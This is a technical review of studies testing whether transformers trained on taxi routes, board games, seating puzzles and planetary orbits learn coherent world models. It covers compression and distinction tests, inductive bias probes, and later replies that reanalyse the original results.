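They trained transformers from scratch on three sets of routes. The first has 2.9 million shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi rides from early 2014. The second has 31 million shortest paths calculated after adding random simulated traffic to the streets. The third has 91 million random walks. On new journeys, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible.

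| Training routes | Likeliest next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first two columns suggest that all three networks have learned the streets and track the taxi's position. (The values of 1.00 are rounded, since every network made some illegal turns.) The other columns suggest that the two shortest-path networks often fail to separate different states and almost never treat equivalent histories alike. The random-walk network separates different states nearly perfectly but fails the compression test for half of the states. It would have scored 100% on compression if the test had used continuations of a single turn,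 so its errors appear only further along the route.

The amount of training probably doesn't explain the random-walk network's advantage over the noisy one, and the kind of route seems to matter more. Both networks have 1.5 billion parameters. The noisy network trained for five passes over 1.7 billion tokens, while the random-walk network trained for one pass over 4.7 billion.

The noisy network's training data partly justify its low compression score, because the turns a taxi has already taken are evidence about which streets have heavy traffic. A good predictor of those rides should therefore predict different continuations after different histories, even when the histories end at the same intersection and have the same destination. If a state is a group of histories that lead to the same predictions, the rides have more states than the map does.

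That explanation does not apply to the random-walk network. Once the position, the destination and the number of turns so far are fixed, the earlier part of a random walk does not help predict the rest. Vafa and colleagues compared histories of equal length, so a perfect predictor of random walks would have scored 1.

### Reconstructed maps and detours

To show the failures on a map, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the streets implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 origin-destination pairs and generated a route for each. Their algorithm then followed every route on a map that had the true intersections but no streets. If a direction matched a real street, the algorithm added that street. Otherwise, it added a false one, up to half a mile long, ending where as many of the following directions as possible would make sense. The algorithm allowed each intersection at most four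 outgoing streets and abandoned routes that required more.

The random-walk network's map includes flyovers and streets labelled northwest that head east. A network with a perfect map could still occasionally make mistakes, so Vafa and colleagues added a control. They took valid routes and changed the label of one randomly chosen street in about 20% of them, matching the share of the network's own routes that were invalid. The map built from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did.

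This control is fair only if the network's mistakes are isolated. Suppose a driver has a perfect map but believes she is six blocks north of her real position. Her next ten turns will fit the streets around the place where she thinks she is, and the algorithm can account for them only by adding a long false street that takes her there. One wrong label in an otherwise correct route needs only a short false street. The control is therefore evidence against the explanation that the network has a good map and makes random labelling errors, but it doesn't rule out that the network has a good map and loses track of its position.

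The detour test shows more directly whether the failures matter. Vafa and colleagues replaced the network's turn with a random legal one at a fixed probability per step, always leaving some way to reach the destination in time. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid rides from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance it fell to 8%, and with a 50% chance no ride was valid. For the random-walk network, 97% of rides were still valid with a 50% chance of a detour, and 74% with a 75% chance. When each detour was the legal turn to which that network gave the lowest probability, 51% of its rides were valid.

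Vafa and colleagues attribute this fragility to an incoherent world model. The fragility does show that a network can produce near-perfect routes and still have serious weaknesses. But the shortest-path network was trained only on shortest paths, so it might have failed because its training data contained no detours, regardless of what map it had learned.

### Othello and chess

In Othello, too, the network trained on random games did better. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained to predict moves, one on championship games and one on synthetic games of random legal moves. Probes and checks of single moves had shown little difference between them. On the compression test, the synthetic network scored 0.98 and the championship network 0.00. On distinction recall, the synthetic network scored 1.00 and the championship network 0.27.

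Part of this gap may come from the threshold, since strong players avoid many legal moves and a network trained on their games may give those moves probabilities close to 0.01. But the detour test, which doesn't use a threshold to decide which moves are allowed, gave a similar result. When each move had a 10% chance of random replacement, only 5% of the championship network's games were free of illegal moves. For the synthetic network, at least 96% of games were free of illegal moves at every replacement rate up to 50%.

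Random training data did not have the same advantage in a study of chess. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) let an attacker play white against a network, making only legal moves and winning if the network's most likely reply was illegal. None of their 24 networks was sound, which they define as choosing a legal move after every valid history. One attacker always played the move that maximized the probability the network gave to any single illegal reply. It won 97% of games against an ordinary next-token network trained on 10 million random games.

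Surprisingly, when white moved at random, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 67% of games, compared with 11% for one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. Even with 500,000 games of each kind, the random ones gave the worse result (95% against 82%). These figures count games rather than moves, and a network that has learned to play well may beat a random opponent quickly and so have fewer chances to make an illegal move. Still, the results are a reason not to conclude from Othello and Manhattan that networks always learn the rules better from random data.

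### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues test general-purpose language models only in their last experiment. In it, three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats, and a series of statements gives information about who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. "A is sitting in seat 2" leaves two arrangements, and "B is two seats away from C" leaves the same two, because B and C must take the end seats. Since both statements lead to the same state, any further statement should be possible after both or after neither.

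The models could write out their reasoning before each answer. Vafa and colleagues first checked that the models could solve puzzles whose statements left only one possible arrangement. For the compression test, the researchers sampled 100 states. For each state, they asked a model about the same five further statements after each of two histories that led to that state. A model failed a state if its answer about any of the five statements differed between the two histories.

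| Model | Accuracy on fully specified puzzles | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 (turbo) | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

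These figures do not quite match the text. Vafa and colleagues write that no model has a compression precision above 40%, but their table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 (110B). Their appendix puts the maximum at 0.35, which is the second-highest score in the table. The text may be older than the Qwen result, or the table may contain a mistake (0.53 is also that model's distinction recall). Every model falls well short of a perfect score either way, but if the table is right, Qwen passed more often than it failed.

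GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle and passed the compression test for only 21% of states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that language models can do well on such puzzles without a coherent world model. The scoring rule makes that conclusion less secure than it looks. Suppose a model always works out the right set of arrangements but gives the wrong verdict on a new statement 5% of the time, independently of everything else. Its two verdicts on a statement agree with probability

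0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905,

and all five pairs agree with probability 0.905⁵, or about 0.61. With errors 16% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.21, which is GPT-4's score. A low score could therefore come from a state that varies with the wording of the history, or from a correct state and unreliable answers about it.

An error rate of 16% on questions about three people and three seats would still be poor. The compression questions are harder than the original puzzles, though, because the model has to keep track of several possible arrangements at once. Sampling several answers to each question would help separate random errors from a consistent difference between the two histories. Vafa and colleagues always took the most likely token, so repeating a question would have given the same answer.

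The Manhattan scores are just as sensitive to rare errors. If each of the 30 sampled continuations had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, half the pairs would fail. Continuations often run to dozens of turns, so a far smaller chance of failure at each turn could produce the same result.

### The threshold and the true automaton

The Manhattan scores also depend on ε. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests on the random-walk network with other thresholds, using smaller samples:

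| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a high threshold, a moderate drop in one probability can make equivalent histories look different. At a very low threshold, the network allows almost every token, so it compresses well but can't separate states. No threshold makes the network perfect. Neither do the two other rules the paper tests, which accept the top few tokens or the smallest set of tokens that covers most of the probability. The conclusion that the network has not recovered the map is therefore robust. How far it falls short is much less certain, because at ε = 0.0001 all three scores are at least 0.79.

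Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by judging only the network's chosen move. Their test therefore doesn't check whether the network recognises every legal move. A chess network that always chose the same legal move in a given position could be sound while ruling out all the others. They accept this because a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold implies that no learner can be sure of finding exactly the right set of sequences from valid examples alone, even for a finite automaton. Generating only valid sequences is a more realistic aim.

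Their method also works without a finite automaton, as long as someone can list the legal moves after each history. Vafa and colleagues need the automaton to find histories that lead to a given state and to decide which continuations are valid. The compression test would be easier to adapt to ordinary text than the distinction test, because it requires only pairs of histories known to be equivalent. For example, "Anna took the cup into the garden, and then Ben closed the window" describes two events that would leave things the same if they happened in the opposite order. But a model could reasonably continue the two versions differently, since the order in which an author tells events is a clue to what comes next.

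### A missing map or a lost position

The random-walk network's compression score of 0.50 does reflect a failure, but that failure could have two causes. The network might have a bad map, or it might have a good map and sometimes lose track of its position on it. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the network's activations to find out which.

They averaged the activations recorded at each intersection to get one vector per intersection, then located the taxi by finding the vector closest to the network's current activations. This gave the right answer on at least 90% of visits for 99.6% of intersections. They also swapped one intersection's vector for another's in the middle of a ride. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn fitted the new position in more than half of the trials, so the network uses this information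 about position. The evidence about streets is weaker. When they inserted an intersection's vector and then fed in a legal turn, the vector for the correct next intersection grew most for 77% of streets.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of histories from the compression test, 94 of which had failed. In every pair, the activations at the end of both histories indicated the correct intersection. The network had therefore treated the two histories as leading to the same place, and the failures arose later, during the continuation.

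A further experiment supports this explanation. It used pairs of 12-turn routes ending at the same intersection and varied only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four turns away, but 0.167 when it was more than 60 turns away. The farther destinations led to longer continuations, in which the network made many more illegal turns. Its signal for the current intersection is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination, a situation that accounts for only 0.1% of the states in ordinary training rides. The vectors of other intersections can then interfere, causing the network to lose track of its location and make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. The control for the reconstructed map did not include this kind of error.

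To correct for lost position, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's vector after every turn, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. Almost a third of the pairs still failed, although the correction should have fixed them all if lost position were the only cause. The correction may have been too weak, or some of the failures may have another cause.

Vafa and colleagues' definition concerns only which continuations a network allows, so by that definition this network still hasn't recovered Manhattan's street map. But it would be wrong to infer from its scores that it has no accurate internal map. That inference could be correct for the two shortest-path networks. Beckmann and colleagues could locate the taxi with the same reliability for only 13% and 17% of intersections, but the linear probes in the original study found the right intersection in more than 90%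 of cases. The two studies read different layers with different methods, and their disagreement leaves it unclear how much information about the taxi's position these networks represent.

### Later uses of the tests

Most later work with the compression test has also used Manhattan. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that training did not converge in one pass over the random walks, so they made six. An ordinary next-token transformer then scored 0.65 on compression. They also trained a transformer to predict its own next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token, which encourages it to summarise the history in a form that it can update. This network scored 0.71, and its reconstructed map had fewer false streets, most of them short. Beckmann and colleagues got lower scores with the same two objectives,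 0.523 and 0.556, so the advantage of predicting activations is probably small.

The results of Teoh and colleagues also show that the compression score is an unreliable guide to performance on detours:

| Training objective | Compression | Valid rides with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several next tokens, predicted separately | 0.64 | 95% |
| Several next tokens, predicted jointly | 0.32 | 87% |
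| Next token and next activations | 0.71 | 95% |

The third network has half the compression score of the first but handles detours slightly better. Vafa and colleagues had cited the agreement between the two measures as support for their tests, but they had seen that agreement in three networks with very different training data.

*Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) adapts the idea to measure neurons instead of behaviour, using the neurons active when a transformer tracks a state while writing out its steps. Its compression score is the number of neurons active after both of two equivalent histories, divided by the number active after at least one of them. Its distinction score is 1 minus the same fraction for two histories that lead to different states. These scores need no threshold on token probabilities, but they require access to the activations.

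The language models in the seating experiment all date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published the same tests on their successors. Reasoning models might make far fewer errors on puzzles with three seats, so the old scores are weak evidence of how they would perform. The closest recent evidence comes from *Grid-Bench* (2026), a different kind of test in which a model receives the starting state of a small artificial world and a list of events, and must give the complete state at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right in 95% of cases after one event but only 13% after 64.

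Even a model that handled each event correctly 97% of the time would end up almost as low, at about 14% after 64 events, if it never recovered from an error. Each model in *Grid-Bench* did recover in some histories, giving a wrong state at one point and the right state at a later one. Because the questions were separate, the model may have worked out the state from scratch and avoided its earlier mistake. Alternatively, a later event may have overwritten the part it had got wrong.

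## Inferring a world model from how a system learns new tasks

The compression and distinction tests measure how a network performs on the task it was trained for. Another approach is to teach the network a new task from a few examples and see how it generalises. Suppose a researcher labels a hundred short stories 1 if Anna's cup ends up in the kitchen and 0 if it ends up in the garden, then trains a language model on them without explaining the labels. If the model already keeps track of the cup, it should label new stories by the cup's location. Otherwise, it may use another cue that happens to fit the hundred stories, such as who carried the cup.

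Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. It measures which functions a network tends to learn when many would fit the data. Despite its name, it does not read activations. Every learning system needs some such tendency. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem implies, loosely, that no learning algorithm does better than another on average if any function could have produced the data, so an algorithm that does well on some functions must do worse on others. A network with a world model ought to do well on functions of the state.

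### Scores for respecting and distinguishing states

The simplest version of the probe has a finite set of states and two possible labels:

1. The researcher chooses a candidate set of states and a function φ that gives the state for any input x.
2. She assigns each state a 0 or a 1 at random and labels a small sample of inputs accordingly, so that inputs in the same state always get the same label.
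3. She adapts a fresh copy of the network to this dataset D, either by fine-tuning (further training, which changes the weights) or by putting the examples in the prompt.
4. The adapted copy predicts a label, m_D(x), for inputs outside the dataset.
5. She repeats this with new random labels and compares the predictions across all the datasets.

The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a dataset may leave the label of an unseen state open. It checks whether the predictions for two inputs change together from one dataset to the next. The first score measures how well the network respects states, and the second how well it distinguishes them:

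R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

For a small example, take two states, kitchen and garden, and four new stories. The cup ends up in the kitchen in K1 and K2 and in the garden in G1 and G2. Anna carries it in K1 and G1, and Ben in K2 and G2. In the labelled stories, Anna usually took the cup to the kitchen and Ben usually took it to the garden. One network learns to go by the cup's location and another by the carrier. There are four ways to label the two states:

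| Labels in the dataset | Location network: K1, K2, G1, G2 | Carrier network: K1, K2, G1, G2 |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen 0, garden 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| kitchen 0, garden 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| kitchen 1, garden 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| kitchen 1, garden 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The location network always gives K1 and K2 the same label, and likewise G1 and G2, so its R-IB is 1. It gives a kitchen story and a garden story different labels in two of the four datasets, so its D-IB is 0.5. That is the highest D-IB a network can get by following the labels, since half the datasets give both states the same label. The carrier network gives K1 and K2 the same label only half the time, so its R-IB is 0.5. It always gives K1 and G1 the same label, and likewise K2 and G2. It gives the other two kitchen-garden pairs different labels half the time, so its D-IB is 0.25.

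Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For two equally likely labels, 2·R-IB − 1 and 2·D-IB would do this. The location network then scores 1 on both, and the carrier network scores 0 on respecting states and 0.5 on distinguishing them. Neither score means much without the other, because a network that gives every input the same label scores 1 and 0, while one that guesses at random scores 0 and 1.

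The scores depend only on which inputs share a state, so the researcher's description of the states doesn't affect the scores. Linear probes are more sensitive to the description. In Othello networks, their results depended on whether researchers labelled the disks as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's.

### States that vary continuously

Two solar systems can be in nearly the same state without being in exactly the same one, and a label can be any number. For such cases, the probe measures how well the prediction for one input could be calculated from the prediction for another:

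I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))].

Here E_D is the average over datasets, ℓ measures the error, and h can be any function from a family the researcher chooses. In the planetary experiment, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is near 0 when the network gives x and x′ nearly equal values in every dataset.

To find out what values to expect, Vafa and colleagues calculate the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state of each input instead of the raw sequence. The oracle fits the labels with a function from an admissible set, such as functions that vary only gradually with the state. They then group pairs of inputs by the oracle's value of I and plot the network's average I for each group. If the network generalises like the oracle, the points lie on a diagonal line.

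The hypothesis being tested includes the choice of admissible set, so a network could hold all the information in the state and still score badly if the functions of the state it finds easy to learn are not the ones in that set.

### Planetary orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let astronomers predict where a planet would be. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler has learned anything like the state used in Newton's theory, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.

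They simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and wrote each system as a sequence of positions, spaced a week apart in half the sequences and six months apart in the other half. They divided each coordinate, which runs from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and used the bins as tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It also did much better than simply repeating each planet's last position, which is a decent guess because planets move slowly. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that baseline's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

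The probe used 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose labels were linear functions of the state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. This pattern was far from the oracle's.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each of the eight planets of the real solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. Its predictions at the other positions were poor, but an oracle that averaged the forces from the two labelled examples with the most similar states did well. Predicting the force didn't require knowing the masses, because they had rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1. With the Sun at the origin, the direction of the force is just the planet's position with the signs reversed.

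In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force across 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the data, on five samples of the network's predictions. They call each sample a galaxy:

| Predictions | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
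| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance r. When the program received the oracle's predictions, it found Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This is hard to accept because, according to their appendix, the five galaxies are random samples from the test predictions of one network, fine-tuned once. If no short formula fits those predictions, the program will return a poor fit, and it can easily return a different one for each sample. The oracle's results show that the program finds a law when there is one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network uses several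 other laws instead.

The planets' masses are another complication, because a planet in these simulations is so much lighter than its sun that its mass hardly affects the positions, although the force on it is proportional to that mass. The researchers partly made up for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the positions contain information about both masses. For this network, the formula was m₁/exp(r), which at least falls with distance but is still wrong.

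### Language models and the force law

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune commercial language models for this test, so they put the examples in the prompt. They gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet in each of five simulated solar systems. They told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun at the origin and gave them the force at ten of the positions, labelled only as an "outcome". The models could reason at length before predicting the remaining outcomes.

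Most of the answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and to 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. These formulas are simpler than the orbital network's, but five solar systems provide only five pairs of masses, so many formulas could match the average force in each system. The distance may also have varied too little to appear in the formulas. In the example prompt, the planet is about 27.0 AU from the sun at the start and 25.6 AU at the end, so the force rises by only about 11%, and a formula without r could be nearly right for that system. Newer models have also since overtaken these three, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

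### Positions on a line and Othello boards

The other experiments use states that a researcher can list or calculate. In the first, a walker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. In the second, the state is the Othello board. For each domain, Vafa and colleagues pretrained five kinds of network on next-token prediction: a transformer, a plain recurrent network (RNN) and three networks related to the RNN (LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2). All five always chose a legal next move on the line, and did so at least 99% of the time in Othello.

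The researchers compared each pretrained network with an untrained one, which started from random weights and learned only from the small labelled datasets. The table gives the score of the untrained network first and that of the pretrained one second:

| Network | Line of five: respects states | Line of five: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
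| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

If the rescaling works as in the example with the cup, the two scores of a network that ignores the state add up to 1. On the line, the untrained transformer's scores added up to 1.01 and the pretrained one's to 1.16. All the other networks gained more from pretraining, and the LSTM's total reached 1.70. Scores fell as the number of positions on the line grew.

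Pretraining on Othello games lowered the transformer's score for distinguishing boards from 0.843 to 0.624 and barely changed its score for respecting them, which went from 0.708 to 0.703. An untrained network has no world model of Othello, so a high score on these measures can't be evidence of one.

The choice of test inputs may explain the untrained transformer's success. Two sequences of moves can lead to the same board only if they fill the same squares. A network could therefore score well by encoding which squares appear in a sequence, without tracking which disks have changed colour. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings that contain the same ten moves in different orders. But they also included every shorter sequence at the start of each opening, which brought the total to 2,100. Sequences of different lengths fill different squares, so the filled squares alone still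 distinguish most pairs of different boards.

A second experiment gives a better impression of what pretraining achieved. The researchers trained the networks to judge three properties of the board: which colour has more disks, whether black has more disks in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more disks along the edges. The transformer's accuracy was:

| Task | Untrained | Pretrained |
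|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more disks | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Top or bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Edge squares | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Pretraining improved the accuracy of all five kinds of network on all three tasks. The transformer had therefore learned something useful about boards that its scores on the inductive bias probe did not reflect.

Vafa and colleagues nevertheless write that networks with better scores on the probe also do better on these tasks. As evidence, they report correlations of 0.477, 0.653 and 0.960 between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but they leave out the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the ten rows of published scores gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, which means that networks with higher ratios tended to do worse. The untrained RNN strongly influences this result, because its ratio is about 23 and its accuracy is among the lowest, but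 the correlations stay negative without it (−0.55, −0.49 and −0.43). At least by this ratio, the published results contradict the claim that the probe predicts how well a network will learn new tasks about the board.

The scores also depend on dataset size. With ten examples instead of 100, the pretrained Othello transformer scored 0.862 on respecting boards and 0.363 on distinguishing them, probably because it gave most inputs the same label. With 500 examples, it scored 0.578 and 0.853. A researcher comparing two networks has to use the same number of examples for both, and a different number might change the result.

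### Boards with the same legal moves

If these networks do not generalise by the true board, they may generalise by something coarser, such as the set of legal next moves. Next-token training on random legal games rewards a network for predicting legal moves, and two different Othello boards can allow the same moves. In the simpler case of the walker on a line of five positions, she can go left or right from position 2, 3 or 4.

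Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole board. The predicted boards often had mistakes, but the legal moves on them frequently matched those on the true boards, so the networks had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves.

Vafa and colleagues then calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different boards, depending on whether the two boards had the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, so it was more likely to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. On the line, the corresponding scores were 0.710 and 0.626. All five kinds of network showed a gap in both domains, and the researchers report that every gap is statistically significant.

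The gap on the line could also arise if the network confuses neighbouring positions. Positions that allow the same moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for other pairs. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also resemble each other in other ways, so a fairer test would compare pairs of boards that differ on the same number of squares. The networks still distinguish many boards with the same legal moves, so the results suggest that they tend to group boards by legal moves, but not that they replace the board with a list of moves.

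One plausible reason for this tendency is that the final layer may lack details of the board that matter only later, as with the location of Anna's cup. Fine-tuning usually adds a new output to that layer, so with only 100 examples the network may mostly use what is already there. If so, the grouping describes the final layer, and earlier layers could still hold the full board. Vafa and colleagues instead favour the interpretation that the networks rely on heuristics, and cite studies that found heuristics inside Othello networks.

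### A reply from Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbital network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set up its training. They object first to the 7,000 bins. Each bin starts training with a random vector, so the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. The best linear prediction of the coordinates from the released network's vectors had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

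Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker" because the force depends on the distance and the distance depends on the coordinates, but that seems too strong. They examined the vectors at the network's input, and a network whose predictions are thousands of times better than repeating the last position must have accurate coordinates in some form. A poor map at the input could still explain why the network learned so badly from a few labels. If neighbouring bins have unrelated vectors, learning the force at one position may not help the network predict it at the position beside it.

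In small experiments with waves in place of orbits, they found that the map improved with more data and deteriorated with more bins:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33),

where D here is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. With twice as many bins, a network would need a little more than twice the data for an equally good map. The benefit of more data became much smaller at large D.

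To solve this, Liu and colleagues dropped the bins and gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues think this is because bins limit the growth of errors. When a network predicts many steps ahead, each prediction becomes an input for the next, and small errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit these errors because every prediction has to land on one of them. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every size of dataset they tried.

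They then varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt²·a(t),

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions therefore has little choice but to compute something like the force. A network that sees a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to look for the quantities that each method would need:

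| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. At context lengths in between, the networks changed gradually from one type to the other.

The short context would not have worked with the original bins. Each bin is 0.014 AU wide, so a planet at Neptune's distance moves about one and a half bins in a week, and the Sun's pull changes that movement by about a thousandth of a bin. Nobody could calculate the force from two positions this coarse, so a network given binned weekly observations has to use a longer history.

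### Which claims survive

Liu and colleagues show that an ordinary transformer can acquire a representation of force from positions alone. It needed only continuous inputs, noise and a short context, none of which contains the law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues do not quite conclude that this is impossible. They call it promising to build physical assumptions into a network, and cite earlier work in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravitation. But readers could easily take their results as evidence against learning by prediction in general, and the reply by Liu and colleagues shows that what a transformer learns depends heavily on how it is set up.

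The reply goes too far in the other direction when it claims that without such built-in assumptions "it is impossible to learn" the law. The experiments show only that certain networks did not learn it well. Even the Keplerian network encoded the force with an R² of about 0.9. The orbits were also simpler than the original ones, with a single planet, the same sun every time and one time step.

Liu and colleagues did not test the original finding about adaptation, so it still stands. They say Vafa and colleagues showed that the network's internal representations lack the law of gravitation, but the original experiments tested the network's predictions after fine-tuning. The evidence in the reply comes from linear probes, with the best layer chosen for each quantity. This evidence doesn't show whether the Newtonian network would learn to predict forces from a few labels, or whether it would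 score well on the inductive bias probe.

The reply strengthens another original claim, that accurate prediction is weak evidence of a Newtonian state. The Keplerian networks predicted future positions better than the Newtonian ones, because fitting a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two points.

It is also debatable whether a Keplerian network lacks a world model. If the sun's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse and its place on it, and the ellipse and place determine the position and velocity. The two descriptions contain the same information in different formats, like the two programs that count the walker's position from opposite ends of the line. The format affects what a network can easily learn next. If the sun's mass changed halfway through an orbit, a Newtonian network would need one change to its force law,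 but a Keplerian network would have to find a new ellipse. The Keplerian network might also score badly on the original probe, whose labels were linear functions of Newton's variables, even if it had lost no information.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closer to a direct test. They kept the bins and a long context, trained transformers of about the original size on 100,000 orbits, and fine-tuned them on 25 force labels per orbit. They scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between it and the true force, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. An ordinary next-token network averaged 0.337 over eight planets and two time intervals. A network that predicted movements relative to the star and also learned to predict changes in its own activations averaged 0.544.

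The design of pretraining therefore affects what a network learns from a few labels, even with bins and a long context. But the better network was still far from Newton's law, since an arrow 57 degrees off would also score 0.544. It was the best of nine designs, and the comparison used one training run of each. Christou and colleagues also found that training on angular momentum (a quantity that stays constant along an orbit) made forecasts much more accurate but had mixed effects on learning forces.

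### Prior representations and fine-tuning

A network that does well after fine-tuning may have had the relevant representation beforehand, or it may have built one from the new labels. Vafa and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the network as a learning algorithm and asking which functions it learns. This is enough for an engineer who wants to reuse a network, but it doesn't establish whether the network kept track of the board while predicting moves.

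The untrained networks are the best control for this, because any success they have must come from the architecture and the new labels. On the line of five positions, the untrained transformer learned almost nothing from 100 labelled examples, so the pretrained one's modest success was mostly due to pretraining. Without this control, the labels alone might have explained that success, since 100 examples include about 20 per position if the positions are equally common, which might have been enough to teach a network to tell them apart. In Othello, the untrained transformer did better than the pretrained one, so the pretrained one's success can't be attributed to pretraining. Vafa and colleagues compare the network's published force predictions with an oracle's but not with an untrained network's, so the results don't show whether pretraining on orbits helped, hurt or made no difference.

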